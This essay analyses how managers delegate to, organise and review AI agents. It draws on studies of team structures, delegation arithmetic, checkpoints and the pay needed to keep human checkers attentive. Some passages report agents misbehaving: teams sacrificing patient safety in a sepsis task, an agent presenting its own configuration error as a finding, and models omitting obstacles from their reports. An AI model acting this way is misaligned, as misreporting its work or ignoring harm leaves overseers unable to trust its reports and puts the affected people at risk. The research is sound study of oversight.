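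The evidence so far is strongest for the first of these, since detailed briefs work, at least on small programs. Agents can gather context by searching files, but *AM-Bench* suggests they don't reliably ask about what they have no reason to suspect. The board game results are the best sign of progress towards the third. Yang also points out that some experience takes a machine as long to gain as a person, because neither can learn from releasing a feature until they have released it and waited to see what happens.

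He also argues that people would find it strange if a coding agent asked about the organisation's priorities for the next six months, so they may never give it the chance to behave like a senior colleague, even when it could. The finance manager might find it just as strange if an agent asked why the director had requested the report, though in this case it would have been an excellent question.

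### One lesson, every copy

Supporters of written instruction can fairly point out that it spreads a lesson among agents faster than any training spreads one through a human department. When the analyst learns the refund rule, one person knows it, and the company has to teach it again when that person leaves. If the manager adds the rule to a shared context file, every later session that loads the file has it, however many agents the company runs. A memo to all staff also reaches everyone, but many will skim it and some will forget it.

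This can make up for a lot of slow learning. An agent that needs ten written corrections where a person would need two may still take less work to teach if the company only has to write them once. The advantage is greatest for facts and firm rules, such as how to handle refunds.

Written instructions work less well for judgement, which people have trouble writing down. A bad lesson also spreads as fast as a good one. When one analyst misunderstands a rule about early renewals, a colleague who learned it differently will probably notice, but if two thousand agent sessions load the same misleading sentence, none of them has a different version to compare it with.

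### What would show that the gap had closed

A convincing test would put agents and new employees in the same job for, say, three months, with the same files, meetings and corrections. Nobody would tidy the agents' notes for them. To measure what they had learned on the job, researchers would then compare each agent's performance on new work with that of a fresh copy of the same model, and each employee's with that of someone who had just started.

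Epoch AI's board game test comes closest, but it measures learning differently for agents and people. It compares agents with a separate run in which they had no time to practise, and compares people with their own first attempts, which Epoch AI says may exaggerate how much the people learned. A game also has fixed rules and a score, while the finance department changes its rules and often can't tell whether a report was good.

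The gap would have closed if agents improved as much as people did on two kinds of work. One is cases that no stored note mentions, such as a region that looks oddly strong for a new reason. The other is work after a rule has changed, when the agent has to drop an old lesson without anyone deleting it. If agents matched people only where a note covered the case, the finance manager could stop repeating the refund rule but would still have to notice that the north looks strange.

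## Dividing work among agents

A good brief doesn't settle whether one agent should do the whole job or several should share it. Managers divide work among people partly because people have different skills, partly because several people working at once finish sooner, and partly because someone who didn't do the work is more likely to notice what is wrong with it. But a team of agents usually consists of copies of one model, which have the same skills and much the same blind spots.

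The speed gained by dividing work carries over best. The finance manager can start eight copies of an agent within minutes and have each go through one region's contracts. Specialisation carries over only partly, because the copies all have the same training, even if one is told it is a tax expert and another a statistician. They can still specialise in what they read. An agent with only the northern contracts in its context window has less text to lose track of than one with the whole company's contracts. The copies then have to pass on what they found, which brings the handoff problems Liu describes.

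### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Independent checking suffers most. Suppose three reviewers read a report, and each misses 20% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If the three reviewers are identical, they all miss the same 20% of errors, so the manager pays for two extra reviews that catch nothing new.

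Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to assume that the three act as one reviewer on a share r of the errors and independently on the rest:

missed by all three = r × 20% + (1 − r) × 0.8%

In this model, r is also the correlation between any two reviewers' misses. When r is 0.25, all three reviewers miss the same 5.6% of the errors, seven times as many as if their misses were independent. When r is 0.5, they all miss the same 10.4%, and adding reviewers can't bring that below 10%.

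Measurements suggest that errors are substantially correlated even between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value for r. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, and the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Copies of a single model presumably share more errors than different models do.

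Copies don't behave identically, though, because a model's output is partly random. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) shows that separate runs of the same agent on the same research task often level off at quite different scores, and that adding much more computing time doesn't close the gap. A second copy may therefore catch a slip or avoid a bad start, but it is much less likely to catch an error that comes from training or a missing fact. Three copies reviewing the revenue report would all read "revenue" the same way if the files didn't show how the company counts it, so r is close to 1 for that error. Three people from sales, accounts and customer support would probably do better, because each knows different things about the contracts.

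### Keeping agents apart for a while

Agents that work together also tend to settle on the same idea too early, according to Lattimer and colleagues. Papailiopoulos uses the term "idea basin" for a region of similar solutions where an agent gets stuck. Agents that work separately don't pull one another into the same basin, but they can't use one another's discoveries.

Lattimer and colleagues looked for a way round this with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Agents working independently solved 8 of the problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and what the researchers call a phased organisation solved 18 (78%).

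The phased organisation separates searching from checking. The system explores alternatives to the line of reasoning it would otherwise follow. Whenever one of them produces a promising answer, a team of agents checks it, so the checkers have a definite answer to examine before they need to agree on anything. People who run meetings do something similar when they ask everyone to write down ideas before anyone speaks.

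The improvement over independent agents is large even for so few problems. The lead over the team of four is only five problems, and some of that could be luck. Mathematics also suits this method, because a proof is usually easier to check than to find. The finance manager's checkers wouldn't have that advantage if they didn't know the company's rules.

Papailiopoulos frees stuck agents by splitting each one into several copies at regular intervals. Each copy inherits all the files but starts with an empty conversation, so it keeps the results without the train of thought that led to them. A manager can't do this with a stuck analyst, who would come back from a holiday with the same theory. The copies work separately for a fixed period, and the agent continues from the copy with the best score. Papailiopoulos tested this on 13 research and engineering tasks, some lasting several days. With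 the same amount of computing, the average normalised score was 66% higher than with one uninterrupted run, and 44% higher than with the best of several separate runs.

Sharing discoveries has value too, as Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found when they let agents communicate through a shared folder. The agents had no assigned roles. On the puzzle environments of ARC-AGI-3, a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved as many tasks as about four times that number of agents working alone, though none of the groups solved more than 8%. The other two tests were open-ended:

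| Task | Best of four separate agents | Four agents sharing a folder | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes tightly (Claude Opus 4.6; higher is better) | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits (GPT-5.6 Sol; lower is better) | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

In both tests an agent could measure its progress at any time, so its teammates could tell whether a discovery was worth copying. Park and colleagues report that agents working separately may do better when there is no clear measure of progress or when computing is limited. A revenue report has no such measure, so the finance manager's agents could share a bad idea as readily as a good one.

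### Jobs that divide and jobs that don't

The broadest comparison of team structures comes from Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and structure. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers the system simply joined together
- centralised teams, in which one agent assigned the work and checked the results
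- decentralised teams, whose members debated with one another
- hybrid teams, which had a central agent and also let members talk among themselves.

Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows average success rates and changes relative to the single agent.

| Kind of work | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
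| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −39% | −70% |

Across all six kinds of work, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but the results varied widely by kind of work. The financial questions split naturally into separate parts. In one merger example, one agent read the regulatory news, another read the company's official filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The central agent then combined their findings. A single agent did these tasks one after another and didn't get far enough with any of them.

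In the crafting tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took one step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

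Communication grows faster than the team does. Kim and colleagues fitted this curve to the number of reasoning turns T that n agents took:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent took about seven turns on average. The curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, although most of the experiments used teams of three or four, well below that size. Since the budget was fixed, every turn spent on messages left one fewer for the task. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, or roughly 3,600 words. The results of Park and colleagues suggest that a manager who can pay for more computing may lose less by adding agents.

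Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The table fits this rule fairly well, except that extra agents helped slightly on the office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical evidence for the rule is weaker than the paper implies. Its robustness checks give the most support to the finding that teams do well where single agents do well. The tendency for extra agents to help less as the single-agent baseline rises is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for there being only six kinds of work.

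Their 17-fold figure for error amplification among independent agents is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents did.

The main experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to much smaller ones. Kim and colleagues later tried three newer models on web research:

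| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

Teams still helped, especially where the single agent was weakest. But the formula that had correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out cases among the older models now predicted the hybrid team for all three, and it was wrong each time. Rules about team structure probably won't outlast the models they were based on by much.

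The structure also matters when the number of agents stays the same. Lattimer and colleagues had ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams in a test called ProgramLab. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, and which one was better depended on the task. A manager who has decided to use ten agents therefore still has to choose how to organize them, and may need a different structure for the next job.

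### Two programmers and one file

Some jobs are harder to divide than they look. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing some of the same code. In one task, an agent changed how a program saves images while its partner added backups to the same process. The agents worked on separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two agents' work and tested both features.

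Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that split two features between them succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both. Talking to each other reduced direct clashes between the two sets of changes but didn't raise the success rate. Agents left questions unanswered or sent warnings too late to be useful. Some agreed on a plan and then ignored it, or overwrote a partner's code because they assumed everything would merge cleanly.

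The comparison favours the single agent in one respect, because it could read both feature descriptions while each member of a pair saw only its own. A manager could give both agents both descriptions, but that might not be enough, since agents also broke promises they had made after learning what their partner was doing.

Agents running on newer models can write the features well enough, but they still have trouble combining them. CooperBench (2026), the project's reports site, published further tests in May with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some pairs could now fetch each other's changes while they worked, but they sometimes copied so much that both submitted the same code, with one of the features missing. Teams with a lead agent resolved most of their conflicts, but the lead became a single point of failure, and 87% of these teams' remaining failures came from a broken or incomplete merge.

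A manager can avoid much of this by choosing carefully how to divide the work. The finance manager's division by region works well because the northern total doesn't depend on the southern one. If one agent handled refunds for the whole company while another handled renewals, both would have to change the figures for any customer who renewed early and then got a partial refund.

### A problem that is nobody's job

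Even a clean division of work can leave out a concern that applies to the whole task. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using five Claude models on tasks where an agent or a team had to weigh safety against business results.

In the main task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody could achieve both. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which costs:

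(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of agents to see which goal would be sacrificed. In the team, a project manager agent split the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

| Model | Drop in sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
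|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

The teams' programs saved money by sending home patients whom the same model, working alone, would have treated. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest drop. In a second task, building a news recommender without spreading misinformation, it had the smallest drop, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So a manager can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from the same team's behavior on another job.

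Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in 1968 with experiments on bystanders in an emergency. To look for it among agents, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts of every run and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, whether any had noticed patients coming to harm, and what they then did about it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Some agents explained the problem away or treated it as someone else's.

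These behaviours account for most of the gap. The next table shows how many percentage points more cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The middle column gives the same difference after controlling for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain after controlling for the three behaviours | Share explained |
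|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 3 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26 | 6 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15 | 14 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 | 62% |

The researchers didn't control which teams tested their program, so testing may not have caused the better results. The three behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

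### Why naming one agent helped

Most of the obvious remedies failed. Reviewing every module made no reliable difference, whether the reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the project manager, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the project manager didn't close the gap either. The group chat gave partial improvements with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

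The most informative failure was an instruction that made all eight coders personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and told them to fix any problem they saw, no matter whose module it came from. Each coder could still leave the work to the others. The safety lead had much the same duty and the same freedom to change any file, and the main difference was that only one agent had the job. Giving it to one agent usually worked, though less consistently with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

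The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing the task, setting out what a safe system had to do. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own modules, though it didn't lead them to test more or notice more harm. Combining it with a lead was the most reliable remedy in both programming tasks. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent.

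People in groups may hold back because they expect to share the blame or don't want to look foolish. Srinivasan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for agents, which is that training teaches them to follow their instructions closely and not to take initiative outside their task. Users usually want this, but if a project manager assigns eight modules to eight agents and makes none of them responsible for the assembled program, they will all leave it alone. The manager can fix this with an instruction.

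The finance manager could do the same by first writing down what an acceptable report must never do, then making one agent responsible for the whole final report, with permission to send back or correct any region's figures.

### Whether people need to design the team

Ethan Mollick, who had argued that directing agents is a management problem, no longer thinks managers need to do much of the organising. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (October 2026), he wrote that he had wrongly expected organising agents to take careful construction, like building a company. He sees this as another case of the "bitter lesson", the observation in AI research that general learning methods keep overtaking elaborate systems designed by people. Agents learned to find their own information and plan their own steps, and he thinks they are now learning to organise their own work.

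The experiments partly support him. Park and colleagues assigned no roles, and their teams still beat the previous best results. But Pappu, El and colleagues found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams coordinating without fixed roles or workflows can hold back their most expert members. The gains in the ArXivMath test also came from a structure that researchers had designed after reading about human organisations. Models may come to choose such structures themselves, which would remove the researchers' advantage.

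When an agent divides the work, a manager should still check that someone is responsible for the safety of the whole. An agent also divided the work for the sepsis teams, and it produced eight sensible modules that fitted together into a working program. But it put nobody in charge of the whole program's safety until a person told it to.

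## Checkpoints, review and the cost of checking

However many agents worked on a job, a person usually has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. An agent may take a few minutes to write a report that its manager needs an hour to check. Checking is therefore a much larger share of the total work than it is with a junior employee, and it sometimes takes more time than the agent saves.

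### When handing over a job saves time

Mollick's post on One Useful Thing has a rule for deciding when to delegate. It uses three quantities: the H hours the manager would need to do the job alone, the C hours it takes to brief the agent, wait and check the result, and the probability p that the result is good enough. A manager who tries the agent first always spends C hours, and spends another H if the work is bad. The average is C + (1 − p)H hours instead of H, so the time saved is:

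H − [C + (1 − p)H] = pH − C

Delegation saves time on average when p, the agent's chance of success, is larger than C ÷ H, where C is the time it takes to check the work and H is the time a person would take to do the job. If a job takes an hour and checking takes half an hour, the agent has to succeed more than 50% of the time, and even a 90% success rate saves only 24 minutes on average. For a ten-hour job with the same half-hour check, a success rate above 5% is enough.

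Mollick takes his numbers from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compared AI work with that of experienced professionals. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to SmartBrief's *The AI management advantage will decide the next productivity race*. The tasks took people seven hours on average, checking the AI's version took an hour, and GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the human in 72% of cases. With one hour of checking and nothing else, the formula gives:

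0.72 × 7 − 1 ≈ 4 hours saved

Mollick's own figure is 3 hours. That implies C is about 2, so he seems to have allowed roughly another hour for writing the brief.

The 72% is the weakest number here. GPT-5.2 is now an old model, and 4o4-ai, summarising a later post by Mollick, gives a rate of 82% for newer ones. With C at 2 hours, that would raise the saving from about 3 hours to 3.7. But both percentages measure how often a model won or tied against an expert, not how often a manager could accept its work. A report can be fine for an internal meeting even if an expert's was better. A winning report can still be useless if it counts revenue differently from the company, since a judge who didn't know the company's method might well have preferred the agent's version for its polish.

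Lowering the standard for acceptable work raises p. Fortune (2026) reported that MIT researchers estimate most models will do 80% to 95% of text-based tasks to a "minimally sufficient" standard by 2029, but the researchers think automation may still be some way off in fields that tolerate few errors.

After a failure, the manager can also try again, which is worthwhile if the new attempt's chance of success is above C ÷ H. That chance is probably lower than 72%, because jobs that fail once tend to be the hard ones. If the brief lacks a fact, every attempt with the same brief may fail in the same way, so a failed attempt helps most when it shows the manager what to add.

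### Errors that get through

So far the manager has recognised bad work every time. Suppose instead that 30% of bad work slips through, and that each missed error eventually costs L hours, including the time to redo the job. With H = 7, p = 0.72 and C = 2, there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|
| The work is good | 0.72 | 2 |
| The work is bad and the manager catches it | 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196 | 2 + 7 |
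| The work is bad and gets through | 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084 | 2 + L |

The average time is now:

2 + (0.196 × 7) + 0.084L ≈ 3.37 + 0.084L

Doing the job alone takes 7 hours, and delegating it saves 3.63 of them before counting errors that nobody has noticed. Roughly one delegated job in twelve contains such an error, so the expected loss is 0.084L, where L is the number of hours the error wastes. Delegation stops saving time once L exceeds about 43 hours, or about a week of someone's work. A wrong chart label wastes a few minutes, but if the finance director hires three people for the northern region because of a wrong total, the company will lose far more than 43 hours.

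If 3% of the manager's own reports would also contain an equally damaging error, the break-even point rises to about 61 hours. But the assumption that only 30% of bad work slips through may be too optimistic, since managers in the org-chart experiment missed more than half the planted errors.

The same arithmetic helps with deciding how long to check. If one more hour of checking halved the share that slips through, from 30% to 15%, the manager would catch an extra 0.042 bad reports per job and have to redo them. The extra hour pays for itself if:

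0.042 × (L − 7) > 1

This is true when L is above about 31 hours. The finance director's report is worth the extra hour, but a summary for the weekly team meeting probably isn't.

### Success rates in research and office work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, comes close to measuring p for the company's own researchers by estimating how often agents complete a delegated research task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates for two task lengths. The last column below applies Mollick's rule to the October rates, using the midpoint of each range as H.

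| Time a person would need | March | October | Longest C that still saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2 hours 6 minutes |

Agents fail more often on the longer tasks, but researchers can justify more checking on them because each success saves more. The improvement since March may overstate the models' progress, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Choosing better tasks is part of managing well, so either explanation is good news for people who direct agents.

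The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. On a three-hour task, the first rate would justify about 2 hours 20 minutes of briefing and checking, and the second about 45 minutes. Mollick's formula also leaves out the price of the agent. The median researcher here used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

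Agents can finish many jobs with some human help that they can't finish alone. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an article on an earlier OpenAI report, says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A manager who checked only the finished work would have lost some of those successes.

Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

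With p at zero, Mollick's formula gives a loss of C hours on every job. But people don't usually throw away a draft that is 82% right. If R is the time needed to repair bad work, which may be much shorter than H, the saving becomes:

H − C − (1 − p)R

On a seven-hour job with C = 2, an agent that never produced acceptable work would still save time if repairs took less than five hours. But a score of 65% doesn't mean that 35% of the work remains. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the October round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that models may meet the easy criteria and miss the hard ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

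### What review caught

The most instructive error from Epoch's October round came from a pilot experiment by GPT-6 Astra. While testing other models, the agent set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who checked the percentages against the data would have found them correct. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have had to ask why so many runs were empty, which takes some knowledge of how such experiments go wrong.

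In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer made a clean one. Epoch's staff could see the clutter at once, though it would be hard to write a rule for detecting it. The weaknesses in the November round were harder to see. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a manager should be wary of asking the agent whether its report is good enough.

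Review also found errors in much more advanced work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Someone who checks only the last manuscript in such a chain could spend days checking sound reasoning that rests on a false result.

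OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps in the best models no longer involve simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to check for. A reviewer can follow a checklist to confirm that the regions add up to the total, but needs to know what the interesting part is to notice that the report missed it.

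Sometimes an agent's work needs less checking. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

Reviewers rely partly on the agent's own account of what it did, and that account can leave out problems. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of two models, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

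In the revenue report, the obstacle might be a file of September contracts that won't open. The agent estimates September from July and August and delivers a total that looks normal and adds up. A reviewer with no reason to suspect the file will probably accept the total. If such omissions meant that 60% of bad work got through instead of 30%, the break-even loss from a missed error would fall from 43 hours to about 25.

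OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The finance manager could put a similar line in the brief: "List every file you could not open, every step you skipped and every figure you estimated." A junior who hides an obstacle may fear looking incompetent, and a manager may need months of calm reactions to change that. With the agent, written instructions prevented many of the omissions but not all, so it is still worth comparing its list with the session log when a lot depends on the result.

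### Approving each step

The manager can also supervise work in progress. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's default settings require approval for every file change and every command, so nobody can start a large task this way and walk away.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that people approve 93% of an agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless. But someone who approves thirteen requests for every one they reject will find it hard to read the next request closely. Willison calls this confirmation fatigue, and doesn't believe that asking people to click "OK" every few steps leads to safe behaviour.

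People who use agents a lot tend to stop working this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had completed. In this study, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with no manual approval of actions | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
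| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The data fit that interpretation but don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, and some may have changed a default setting just because it annoyed them.

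People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% when the user had changed the requirements. Claude Code also stopped itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude sorted these reasons into categories itself, so the percentages are approximate.

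People seem to be less involved in the work that is hardest to check. In a sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, though, so a manager could approve those and let most of the others go ahead. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo most changes. In an accounts department that sends invoices and payments, a higher share of actions would probably be irreversible.

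### Where to put a checkpoint

Approving every command gives the manager many decisions, most of them trivial. A checkpoint works better just before the agent builds on an assumption. The finance manager could ask the agent to stop before drawing any charts and send its definition of revenue and the total for one region. Reading this takes two minutes, and anyone who knows how the company counts contracts will see the mistake.

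This changes the purpose of a checkpoint. With a junior, it mainly prevents three days of wasted work. A wasted morning doesn't matter to an agent and matters little to its owner, so an agent's checkpoint mainly saves the manager's time, which is more valuable. A wrong definition is much easier to spot in one sentence than in a finished report with charts, so an early checkpoint raises p before the manager has spent most of C.

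Another good place for a checkpoint is just before a step that is hard to undo. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had one decision to make and had the test results to base it on.

Results can improve even as people intervene less. Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have learned where to step in, but the models and the product also improved during that period.

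### How many agents one person can follow

Span of control is the number of workers one manager can direct and check well. A rough upper limit for agents follows from two quantities: the time T that an agent works unattended, and the time A that a person then has to spend on it before it can continue. While one agent works for T hours, the manager can attend to T ÷ A others, so the largest number that one person can keep busy is:

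n = 1 + T ÷ A

An agent that monitors a training run for three hours and then needs ten minutes of attention allows a span of 19. An agent that writes a report in 20 minutes and needs two hours of briefing and checking allows a span of just over one. A second report-writing agent would spend nearly all its time waiting. Faster agents therefore reduce the span unless checking also gets faster. The real limit is lower than the formula suggests, because people lose time and forget details whenever they switch between jobs.

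In September 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. The Rundown AI reported that by October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents at once. A researcher who spent eight hours doing nothing but supervising 5.7 agent workdays could give each hour of agent work about ten and a half minutes of attention.

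These figures count the agents people ran, so they don't show how many anyone followed well. Running four at once is common at one laboratory, where many of the agents do jobs such as watching training runs. To find a safe span, researchers would have to plant errors in the agents' work and count how many of the errors people miss as the number of agents rises. Until someone does that, Osmani's advice to limit work in progress is sensible, and the length of the review queue is a good guide to where to set the limit. If finished reports wait until the next day to be read, the manager already has too many agents.

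### The price of attention

Many companies will ask employees to check their agents' work. When an AI system rarely fails, those employees have to put effort into reviewing work that is almost always correct. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep them attentive rises sharply as the system improves. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

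A simple version shows why. Let ε be the chance that the agent's draft is wrong, and q the chance that a careful check catches the error. The effort of a careful check is worth k dollars to the checker, who earns a bonus of R dollars for each document that turns out to be correct. Without checking, the checker earns the bonus with probability 1 − ε. Careful checking raises this to 1 − ε(1 − q). The effort therefore adds εqR to the checker's expected pay, and it is worth making only if εqR is at least k, or:

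R ≥ k ÷ (εq)

With k = $10 and q = 0.9, the necessary bonus is:

| Drafts that contain an error | Bonus per correct document |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $111 |
| 1 in 100 | $1,111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $11,111 |

The company may want the check and still refuse to pay for it. If one draft in 100 is wrong and a missed error costs $5,000, a careful check takes $10 worth of effort and prevents an average loss of $45 (0.01 × 0.9 × $5,000). But to get an employee to make that effort, the company would have to pay a bonus of $1,111 on nearly every document. According to Wharton's summary, a rational company might instead delay the better AI system, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

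Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and checkers are indifferent to risk, expected pay has to grow at least as fast as 1 ÷ ε. Random spot checks of real documents don't avoid this, because the checker still gains from effort only when the agent has made a mistake. With more complicated pay rules, the minimum expected pay they can prove is necessary grows more slowly, but still without limit as ε approaches zero.

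The paradox depends heavily on the assumption that the checker's pay can never fall below zero, which rules out fines for missed errors. If the company could impose them, a fine of $1,111 would motivate the checker just as well as the bonus, and a careful checker would rarely have to pay it. Real employers can't usually impose such fines, but they can dismiss a careless checker or pass one over for promotion. Real checkers may also take pride in their work. The paradox is therefore probably weaker among long-serving staff than among people paid per document, though professional norms alone won't sustain attention, according to Wharton's summary.

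It also helps if the agent's mistakes are predictable. In the example with one wrong draft in 100, suppose all the errors occur in contracts with unusual payment terms, which make up a tenth of the total, so one in ten of those drafts is wrong. The company can ask for careful checks on those contracts alone, and the bonus falls from $1,111 to $111. Wharton's summary gives this as a reason to prefer systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.

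Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The company deliberately puts a mistake into a small share ρ of the drafts and pays a bonus b for each one that the checker corrects. In the simple model, careful checking is now worthwhile if:

b ≥ k ÷ (ρq)

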